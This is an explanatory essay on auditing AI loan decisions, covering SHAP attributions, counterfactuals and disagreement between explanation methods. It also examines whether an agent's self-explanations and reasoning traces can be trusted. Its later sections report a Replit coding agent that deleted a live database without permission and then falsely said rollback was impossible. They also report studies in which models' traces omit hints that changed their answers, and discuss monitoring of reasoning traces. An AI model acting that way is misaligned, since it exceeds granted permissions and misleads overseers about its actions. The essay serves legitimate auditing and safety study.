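In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) calculated scores for single words. They trained a small language model to find toxic comments on news sites, and it wrongly flagged 118 of 4,000 test comments. In some of these errors, a single word, such as a swear word or a political term, received most of the score. They examined only selected examples, so their results do not show how often one word receives most of the score. A platform could use these scores to tell a user which word triggered a comment's removal.

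Single words are difficult to use as factors because their effect depends on the words around them. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) used a financial language model that scores how positive a sentence is, from −1 to 1. In a sentence about strong earnings, "strong" received a value of 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When "strong" was replaced with "stable", "stable" received 0.57 and the value for "earnings" rose to 0.34.

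For longer texts, Chen and Guo treated whole sections as factors. They gave GPT-5.2 the risk chapters of companies' annual reports and had it rate the risk from 0 to 10. They calculated Shapley values for the sections under each heading, using an empty text as the reference, and repeated the calculation 30 times. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 scored 10.0. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of this, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.92 to 4.15. Market and liquidity risks accounted for 2.75, and general risks for 0.22.

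The bank collapsed in March 2023, and the authors take the result as a sign that the method picked out the right risks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 came out long after the collapse and its training data may have covered it. Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also scored 10.0, so the rating did not distinguish a bank about to fail from one of the largest in the United States. A test that removed sections was more convincing. Removing the highest-scoring sections changed the rating much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, which suggests that the scores reflect how the model behaves, whether or not its ratings of the banks were sound.

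The same risks were also sorted under standard headings to make the two banks easier to compare. Credit risk at Wells Fargo rose from 2.16 to 3.18 and became the largest factor, mainly because some mortgage risks now came under it. A lender that groups the facts in a loan file could move a reason up or down the list in the same way.

A text also needs a reference to be compared with. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses Shapley values to break down a model's answers to survey questions, mentions that a piece of information can be neutralised simply by giving it a neutral value, such as a long-run average, or by leaving it out. Chen and Guo tried a third option, using the 2020 report of the shoe company Crocs as the reference for its 2021 report. The section on economic risks scored −0.70 because the newer report described less danger from the pandemic. Chen and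 Guo would not expect any section on risks to score below zero if the reference were an empty text.

Editing the text can also affect the model in ways the auditor didn't intend. If the auditor deletes the date from "The contract ends on 30 June", the model receives a broken sentence and may respond to the gap. "The contract is permanent" reads better, but the edit has to fit the rest of the file. If the auditor changes an applicant's time in the job from four months to five years, but the bank statements still show a salary from another employer last autumn, the agent might raise the rating because the mismatch looks like fraud. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the change to time in the job. Wachter and colleagues warn more generally that an altered case has to be possible as well as close to the real one.

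### How many runs does it take?

Testing every combination of *n* factors takes 2ⁿ versions of the file. Three facts require 8 versions, ten require 1,024, and a letter of 30 sentences requires more than a billion. At 100 runs per version, even the small loan example takes 800 runs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that longer texts also need more altered samples before the estimates become reliable. It trains a separate model to predict the Shapley values, which avoids the extra runs, but an auditor then has to trust the estimates of a second model.

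Random outputs cause another problem, which *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses. The same combination of inputs appears several times in the calculation. If the software reruns the model each time, the answers differ and the values may no longer add up to the total. Storing and reusing each answer solves this and reduces the number of runs, but the paper warns that it can make the model look less random than it is.

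The loan calculation uses eight stored means, so the values add up to exactly 50, but each mean still contains some chance variation. With a standard deviation of 12 points and 25 runs per version, B's contribution would exceed A's by 2.5 points, give or take 4.7, so the auditor could not say which contributed more. With 100 runs, the margin of error shrinks to about 2.4 points, which is barely enough to show that B contributed more.

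Removing one fact at a time takes much less computation, since it needs only one extra version of the input per fact. Naudot and colleagues compared this shortcut with full Shapley values on gpt-4.1-mini, which had to name a patient's disease from a list of symptoms. The shortcut's running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, while the full calculation's grew exponentially. But the shortcut's agreement with the full calculation varied considerably across different numbers of symptoms.

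### Twenty-one facts about a loan

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied SHAP to a task close to the lender's. They gave three open language models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, 21 facts about each loan from the platform LendingClub and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. A full calculation would need more than two million combinations of facts per loan, so the researchers used 4 random orders of the facts and 5 reference cases instead. This took about 440 model calls per loan, compared with the 2,205 they estimated for Kernel SHAP, but still came to about 110,000 calls for their sample of 250 loans.

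They did the same for LightGBM, a conventional program that learns from past loans. Of the ten facts compared, the loan's risk grade, from A to G, mattered most in all three language models. LightGBM relied most on the sub-grade, which divides each grade into five steps. The length of the loan ranked third for LightGBM, with an average score of 0.023, but scored only 0.008, 0.002 and 0.000 in the language models.

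Such results are harder to interpret when inputs are linked, as a loan's grade and sub-grade are. A loan in sub-grade C2 always has grade C, so the split between the two scores is a poor guide to how much the loan's risk class mattered overall. Changing the two inputs separately can also produce an impossible loan, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G4.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compares four small language models with LightGBM at predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. The researchers checked whether each fact pushed the language model's prediction in the same direction as LightGBM's. On average, the directions matched for 55 per cent of the facts in the bankruptcy task, 60 per cent for loans and 58 per cent for licences, when chance would give about 50. These language models are far weaker than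 the best ones of 2026, which might agree with LightGBM more often. Still, a lender that replaces its old credit model with a language model should not assume that the old reasons for refusal still apply, even when both models refuse the same applicant.

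## Do input-based explanations hold up under audit?

Attributions and counterfactual explanations, which come from changing the inputs and rerunning the model, have trouble with two tests an auditor can apply. The first is whether a second auditor, with the same model and the same file, would reach the same explanation. The second is whether the explanation would help to overturn the decision if it was wrong.

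### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

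Nearly all of them accepted that the methods give different numbers, because the numbers measure different things. They objected when methods disagreed about which factors mattered most, their order or the direction of their effect. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found such conflicts were common. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

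On credit data, LIME and SHAP can select mostly the same top factors but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten factors, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. American lenders usually give applicants no more than four reasons, so the ranking determines which reasons an applicant sees.

An auditor who reports only "we used SHAP" has not specified exactly what they did. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two versions of SHAP to the same fraud-detection network, and the rank correlation between their results was only 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

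### Would a fixed method help?

Auditors could agree on one method and one reference group. That helps, but they have to fix more than those two things.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of SHAP twice on the same model and the same refused loan applicant. In the first run, the top three factors were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The model had predicted the refusal with high confidence. The only difference between the runs was that SHAP drew a different sample of other borrowers to fill in the facts it left out.

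The experiments used samples of 100 borrowers, a size that SHAP's official tutorials commonly use. Larger samples give steadier results but take longer. One experiment, on 9,000 cases, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, so an auditor examining a single refusal by a small model has time for a much larger sample. A larger sample would take far longer with the loan agent, which calls a language model several times for every altered file.

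Another remedy replaces the sample with a few typical borrowers, which the software computes from the full data. This made repeated runs more alike, but the scores could be far from those that the full data would give. Two auditors might therefore get similar scores without either matching the full-data result.

To reproduce an input-based explanation, auditors also have to prepare the data in the same way. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the model fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. At most 5.8 per cent of the predictions changed, but in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the experiment, the prediction stayed the same while the SHAP scores changed a great deal.

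*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which a lender can't do with a language model bought from a vendor.

Two auditors can get the same figures, apart from any randomness in the model itself, if they explain the same output using the same software version, reference cases, random seed and data preparation. But they agree partly because they made the same choices, much as two accountants agree on a machine's value once they use the same depreciation rule. A firm under audit can therefore influence which reasons the auditor sees if it chooses the explanation method.

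### The same decisions for different reasons

Suppose the auditors fix all of this and the lender then switches to a different model that makes the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether the same decisions come with the same reasons across different models. It used 24 datasets from fields such as health, finance and criminal justice, with five models for each. Four were built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model that adds up fixed points much as a scorecard does.

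The study compared SHAP scores only for cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68 per cent of the test cases. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one.

The applicant with a low income (A), a new job (B) and a missed payment (C) shows how this can happen. Suppose the ratings from her eight test files had come from a tree model. An invented scorecard starts at 10 and adds 5 points for A, 25 for B and 15 for C:

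| Unfavourable facts | Tree model | Scorecard | Decision by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Approve |
| A | 20 | 15 | Approve |
| B | 15 | 35 | Approve |
| C | 30 | 25 | Approve |
| A and B | 25 | 40 | Approve |
| A and C | 40 | 30 | Approve |
| B and C | 50 | 50 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 60 | 55 | Refuse |

The two models agree on every decision. But the Shapley values for her refusal are 10, 12.5 and 27.5 in the tree model, and 5, 25 and 15 on the scorecard. One model's main reason is the missed payment and the other's is the new job. With *d* for the difference in a fact's rank between the two lists and *n* for the number of facts, the rank correlation is:

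1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5

A scorecard that gives each fact a fixed number of points can't capture the extra effect of missing a payment while in a new job. It has to spread that effect over the separate facts, and many different sets of points lead to the same decisions.

If the data were purely additive, meaning each fact added the same risk regardless of what else was in the file, both kinds of model would learn the same points, given enough data, and their explanations would match. Otherwise, according to Thackshanaramana's theorem, the gap remains however much data there is. Few lenders can count on additive data, because debts matter more to someone with an unstable income.

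The kind of model probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Neural networks of the same design, trained on the same data, still fell below 0.5 in 34.4 per cent of comparisons. When the study used LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP in the main experiment, so some of the disagreement may come from SHAP. The study did not include language models.

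### Does only the deployed model matter?

A lender could reply that it used one model to refuse this applicant, so an explanation of another model's output is irrelevant. This is largely right in law, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and each set of Shapley values can accurately describe its own model.

But the same argument rules out explaining the agent through a small, readable model that makes the same decisions. In the loan example, such a model would reproduce every decision but show the wrong main reason.

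The lender also has to justify its choice of model. Thackshanaramana looked at 200 people for whom a tree model and logistic regression made the same prediction about income. The tree model's top factors were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would notice sex among the logistic regression factors, but the tree model's factors shouldn't reassure them either, because the relationship field in this dataset can be "husband" or "wife".

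An auditor with several equally good models can measure how much a reason depends on which model is used. Thackshanaramana's reliability score is the average rank correlation between all pairs of models for one case. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89 per cent of the time when they scored above 0.7, and 34 per cent of the time when they scored below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same data as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

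None of this settles a conflict between two methods applied to the deployed model, since both claim to explain the same one.

### When the deciding fact scores zero

Auditors can agree on a figure and still be misled by it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example, rescaled here to loan ratings. The model uses two facts, and the four possible types of applicant are equally common:

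| Applicant | Rating |
|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job | 60 |
| Missed payment, settled job | 60 |
| No missed payment, new job | 80 |
| No missed payment, settled job | 0 |

The applicant has a missed payment and a new job. Once the model knows about the missed payment, her rating is 60 whatever her job. The average rating is 50, so SHAP has 10 points to divide:

- If the missed payment comes first, the expected rating rises from 50 to 60. The new job then adds nothing.
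- If the new job comes first, the expected rating rises from 50 to 70, the average of 60 and 80. The missed payment then lowers it to 60.

The missed payment therefore gets (10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0, and the new job gets (0 + 20) ÷ 2 = 10. The missed payment determines her rating but gets no points, while the new job gets all of them even though changing it would not affect her rating.

The arithmetic is correct. The zero means that two opposite effects cancelled out, but a loan officer would probably take it to mean that the missed payment didn't matter. An auditor can catch this by also changing one fact at a time. Changing the job to a settled one would leave the rating at 60, while removing the missed payment would raise it to 80.

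Létoffé and colleagues propose a different score, which gives credit to a set of facts only if those facts guarantee the output. Here the missed payment would get all the credit. For a complex model, checking every possible input takes too long, so their software checks a sample. The example is contrived, because few lenders would want a model that penalizes people for a clean payment record. It proves that misleading scores are possible, and the paper describes similar cases in models with smooth outputs. But an auditor cannot infer from these cases how often misleading scores occur in real credit models.

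### Can attributions still find errors?

Many practitioners would accept all this and say they use attributions to look for faults, not to prove anything. LIME, for example, exposed the text model that relied on the word "Posting". *XALIGN* (2026) suggests an approach that seems sensible at first glance. In its credit example, three methods agreed about the length and size of the loan, which counts as evidence that these mattered. They agreed less about age, so an auditor should be more careful there.

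However, methods can agree and all be wrong. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a faint watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in the first network than in the others.

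Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the scores, while whether it had been a useful clue in training or evenly split between the classes explained no more than 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network, gave similar results.

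Some of these scores could be faithful to the network, since it might still react to a watermark that was uninformative in training. But they are a poor guide to whether the network had learned a shortcut, and an ordinary performance test was better. When the network trained on the misleading photographs was tested on pictures with the watermark evenly spread, its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

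The study covers one type of image network, and most of the methods it tests need access to the model's internals, so it does not show that SHAP scores for a loan file have the same fault. The lender could run a similar check by adding a conspicuous but irrelevant sentence to some files. If the method gives that sentence a high score even though removing it doesn't change the rating, the score doesn't reflect the sentence's effect on the rating.

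*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) measured the accuracy of explanations directly, using artificial data where the true contribution of each factor is known. The rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the true contributions was 0.64 when the factors' effects added up, and 0.47 when the factors interacted in pairs. LIME's fell from 0.70 to 0.23. Katakam's own method did slightly better than both. These figures may understate the methods' accuracy, because the networks had fitted even the random errors in their training data and so may have used factors that the benchmark treats as irrelevant. On two real datasets, all the methods were about equally good at finding the factors that mattered overall.

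Attributions are therefore useful as leads. If one points to the employer's name, the auditor should change the name in several files and see whether the decisions change. The same caution applies when researchers use SHAP to check other explanations, as AlMarri and colleagues do with the reasons language models give for their credit ratings. If the SHAP attributions and the stated reasons conflict, either could be wrong.

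### Was this decision wrong, or one like it?

Suppose an explanation passes every check so far. The applicant still needs to know whether it gives her grounds to have the refusal reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that it usually doesn't. They distinguish several ways in which a decision can be wrong. Say the lender wants to approve everyone with more than a 90 per cent chance of repaying:

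- The refusal is *normatively* incorrect if she would in fact have repaid. Nobody can observe this when the lender decides.
- It is *epistemically* incorrect if the lender's own rule, applied to her true facts, would have approved her. For instance, 94 per cent of people with her facts repay, but the model puts the figure at 80.
- It is only *somewhere* incorrect if the model decides some similar case wrongly, which may not be hers.

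A refusal can be justified by the evidence and still be the wrong decision. If a loan applicant is given an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and that figure is right for people like her, the lender followed its rule by refusing her, even if she would have repaid.

Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can arguably show only that there is an error somewhere near the case. Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, finds a set of facts that almost always leads to the same decision. In the loan example, a new job together with a missed payment is an anchor for refusal, whatever the applicant's income.

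A model trained on German credit data illustrates the argument. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 38 more. According to LIME, a larger loan also counted in the applicant's favour. Both results look absurd. The refusal may have been right and the approval of the larger loan a mistake, although most people would conclude that the refusal was the mistake.

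Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves people whose true chance is between 25 and 75 per cent. It refuses one applicant with a 20 per cent chance and approves another with 26 per cent. The refused applicant can show that someone almost identical got a loan, but the error was approving that other person.

Anchors have the same limitation. An experienced loan officer may know that large savings are enough to justify a loan. If the model refuses everyone with a new job and a missed payment, even those with large savings, it must be wrong about some of them. Finding this error does not help an applicant who has no savings.

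The German model was a decision tree deliberately grown too large. It was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. The example illustrates the logic but is little evidence of how often good models behave like this.

The argument also covers only mistakes about the applicant's chance of repaying and excludes ethical objections. If changing only the applicant's race turns her refusal into an approval, the auditor has strong evidence of discrimination in her case, whether or not she would have repaid.

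### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards.

**Equally accurate models can disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random starting weights. Other choices would have given a different model that was just as accurate. Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 approve her. Either 7 or 13 of them are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

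The lender can't train a language model it bought 20 times, but the same reasoning applies to the agent's own randomness. For the first applicant, 17 of the 100 replays ended in approval. Whichever decision is correct, a single run has at least about a 17 per cent chance of being wrong, ignoring sampling error.

Either figure justifies reviewing the refusal, but neither shows that it was wrong, since most of the models and most of the replays produced a refusal. The case for reversal would be much stronger if 13 of the 20 models had approved her and the lender happened to use one of the other 7.

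**Wrong input values.** If the applicant proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the auditor can remove it and run the file again. Her mean rating falls to 25, well under the limit. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable even when the inputs are correct. This is the most convincing of the three for an auditor because it needs only a document and a new run.

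Counterfactuals can help people challenge decisions based on incorrect data. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" does not by itself show that the refusal was wrong, but it does when combined with proof that the applicant never missed a payment. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data that a firm used about them and test a limited number of alternative values.

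The applicant may really have missed the payment, but only because her bank's system failed that day, which her file does not mention. The decision could be correct on the facts the lender had but wrong once the lender considers the bank's letter. The paper shows that, for the best possible models, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

A conventional credit model has no column for a bank failure, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the failure changes her chance of repaying. The automated loan agent could read her letter of explanation and produce a new rating more quickly, but it might respond to the letter's apologetic tone instead of its content. A loan officer should judge whether the explanation is true and relevant before anyone relies on the new rating.

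According to the paper, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence. The case is strongest for the personal data the firm used and for overlooked facts, which people can raise under Article 22's right to express their point of view. A right to try other inputs, or to learn how equally good models would have decided, would need a bolder reading of the law. The Court of Justice did not require either in CK's case. Firms would also object that such access is expensive and could expose trade secrets. The lender could reduce both problems by letting an auditor run the alternative inputs on the applicant's behalf.

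## Can the agent be asked why it acted?

A loan agent that can read an employer's letter can also answer questions, so the auditor could ask it why it refused the loan. The lender may also have stored the notes the model wrote while working out the rating. Both the answer and the notes read like reasons, but the model produces them differently, and they are not equally good evidence.

The notes a reasoning model writes before it responds are its reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that writing these reasoning tokens helps the model plan and solve harder problems. The model's reply to an auditor is a self-explanation, written after the decision.

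Take the applicant with a low income, a new job and a missed payment, whom the lender refused with a rating of 60. A language model chooses each token on the basis of the text before it, so the order of events matters:

1. The model reads the file and writes a trace: "Payment missed in January, new job, low income. High risk."
2. It reads the file and the trace together and writes "60".
3. Weeks later, the auditor asks "Why 60?" The model reads the file, the rating and the question, and writes an explanation.

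The trace can affect the rating because it is part of the input that leads to it, whereas the model writes the self-explanation after the rating is set. To write it, the model calculates which words are likely to follow a loan file, a rating of 60 and a question about the rating. This calculation does not ensure that the words match what produced the 60. If the auditor changed the stored rating to 20 and asked why the agent had approved the loan, the agent would probably write a sensible case for approval.

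If the same version of the model reads the same file again, it recomputes much the same activations, so some of what led to the rating may also shape the explanation. But this is not guaranteed, and the explanation may be wrong, just as people can sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices.

The agent may even have to explain its decision without access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for its o3 and o4-mini models, describes conversations in which the software discards the reasoning tokens after each turn and passes on only the inputs and outputs. An auditor with a stored trace would then have more evidence about the decision than the agent does when explaining it.

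### Who can see the trace?

Lenders often can't store the full trace because the provider doesn't release it. Anthropic's documentation says the visible text is always a summary of the model's reasoning, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 never return the raw trace. In its guide for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI also promises only a summary. The raw trace is available for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says OpenAI's hosted models don't offer it.

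A summary of the raw trace can also omit reasons. If the trace mentioned both the missed payment and the applicant's postcode, the summary might include only the payment. From the summary alone, the auditor could not tell whether the trace had mentioned the postcode.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say that providers withhold traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations. Developers have done this before, when they shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a risk assessment in early 2026.

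A lender's internal auditor is unlikely to get the same access. The lender can use a model with public weights and keep the raw traces, or switch on the summaries and store them with the decision record, labelled as summaries. It has to save the traces or summaries when the agent makes the decision, because asking for the trace later may only produce a new text.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run the commands without permission, that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results, and that he could not roll the database back. Lemkin published parts of the exchange.

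Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion the agent had reported, but the agent was wrong about recovery. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

No log could confirm or refute the agent's claim that it panicked. People often write that they panicked when they apologise for a bad mistake, and a model that has learned from their texts is likely to write the same after a similar mistake. The claim does not show what in the agent's input led it to issue the command. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, which would keep an agent from deleting live data during development, whatever its reason.

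The lender's auditor can sort the claims in an agent's answer in the same way. The auditor can check "I used the letter dated 2 March" against the stored documents and "the customer can't appeal" against the lender's rules, but can test "I was concerned about her stability" only indirectly, through the agent's behaviour.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a trace mentions what really moved an answer, researchers need a case where they know the influence. They usually create one:

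1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours A, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model now answers A, they count the hint as the cause.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is a simple share:

rate of mention = changed answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

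If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the traces mention it, the rate is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

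Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason in writing. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata and information the model wasn't supposed to have. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a long trace is complete.

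Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The average rate for hints that appealed to someone's opinion was 53.9 per cent, lower than for most other hints. A lender therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another, even if both write equally clear traces.

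Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A lender that copies the agent's final answer into its letter to the applicant may therefore leave out a factor that the trace mentions.

These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a trace mentions the hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model can also change its answer to A by chance, and researchers would then wrongly fault its trace for not mentioning the hint. The loan agent approved the first applicant in 17 of 100 replays of an identical file, so one changed decision would not show that a planted fact had caused the change.

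*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it may still report other reasons that contributed to the answer. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. This is a fair defence of the models, but an incomplete trace would still not help an applicant if it left out her postcode as a reason for the decision.

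Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. The lender could ask its model whether applicant X is riskier than applicant Y, and then whether Y is riskier than X. If the model answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, something other than those arguments probably determined the answers.

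### Editing the trace

Another test changes the trace but keeps the question the same. Barez and colleagues propose that if a stated reason can be turned into its opposite without changing the answer, the reason was irrelevant. For the loan, the auditor would change "payment missed in January" to "no missed payments" in the trace, let the model continue from there, and check whether it still wrote "60".

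The rule is too strict in one respect. A model may reach the same answer by several routes, so removing a reason that contributed may not change the answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from earlier research, a model worked out that the square root of 144 is 12. It still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have memorised the answer as well. In the loan test, the model could still read about the missed payment in the file.

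Davies and Bearman describe a related test for hidden meaning, in which researchers reword the trace while keeping its apparent sense. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

Most lenders can't run either test on a hosted model because they never get the raw trace. In its guide, Anthropic also tells developers to send the reasoning blocks back unchanged when they continue a conversation. If a model's weights are public, the lender's own engineers can edit the trace freely.

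### Patients, employees and bank customers

Hint tests mostly use exam questions, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used cases closer to the lender's. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked them to make a prediction about each person and explain it. The predictions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and how a bank customer would respond to a marketing campaign.

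The researchers then measured whether the explanation helped someone else predict what the model would do in a similar case. A second model saw the original case, the answer and a new case that differed in at most two facts. It predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

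If the second model's accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent with explanations, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The gains in the study were between 11 and 37 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

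Yet 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, including 7.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's, were so misleading that all five models used as predictors got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and hit the men.

In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the new case had a different level of education, but no more likely than usual when it had a different sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations were misleading mostly because the models had trouble describing how they used complicated facts, not because they were hiding social bias. This is mildly reassuring about discrimination, but the result is an average over many cases and can't rule out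 discrimination in any single one.

These results probably overstate how reliable the loan agent's explanations would be. The cases were short lists of facts with yes-or-no answers, and some of the explanations came before the answer, which makes them more like traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from training models to explain their own behaviour on more varied prompts, mostly from real users' conversations. A loan file with an employer's letter and three months of bank statements lies somewhere between these two settings. Even on the short cases, about 1 in 13 of GPT-5.2's explanations were badly misleading, which is too many for an auditor to close a complaint on an explanation alone.

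The auditor could ask more specifically for a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change that would have got the applicant the loan. But *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models are bad at giving these explanations. When they were free to name any change, they could find one that reversed their decision, but it was far larger than necessary. No model managed to name changes that were both sufficient and minimal. Telling the models to predict their own answer first made little difference, and those predictions were often wrong.

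A lender that relied on such an answer might tell the applicant to stay in her job for ten years when five would be enough. The lender should find the counterfactual by changing her file and running the agent again, as the auditor did with the eight versions.

### Is the trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is an explanation only if someone has verified it. They say the reasoning in a faithful trace must be sound, include reasons that affected the answer, and leave out nothing important. They collect cases that fail one or more of these conditions. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the error. Another model described the schoolbook method of addition when its internal computation worked differently.

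They also cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. Part of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from the extra computation each token allows, whatever the token means. Their more general argument is that transformers process many things in parallel, so a step-by-step text can report at most some of them.

Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using traces, which help people follow and check an answer, but object to treating traces as sufficient. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented these chains as a way to interpret models.

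Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that traces are incomplete but think they can still reveal a great deal. Their main argument also comes from the transformer's design. While the model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model with 80 layers can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps. To continue past that limit, it has to write a token and feed it back into the first layer. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text, much as a person needs paper for a long calculation.

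The argument applies only when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasons, but it doesn't need to, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace in these cases is not strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

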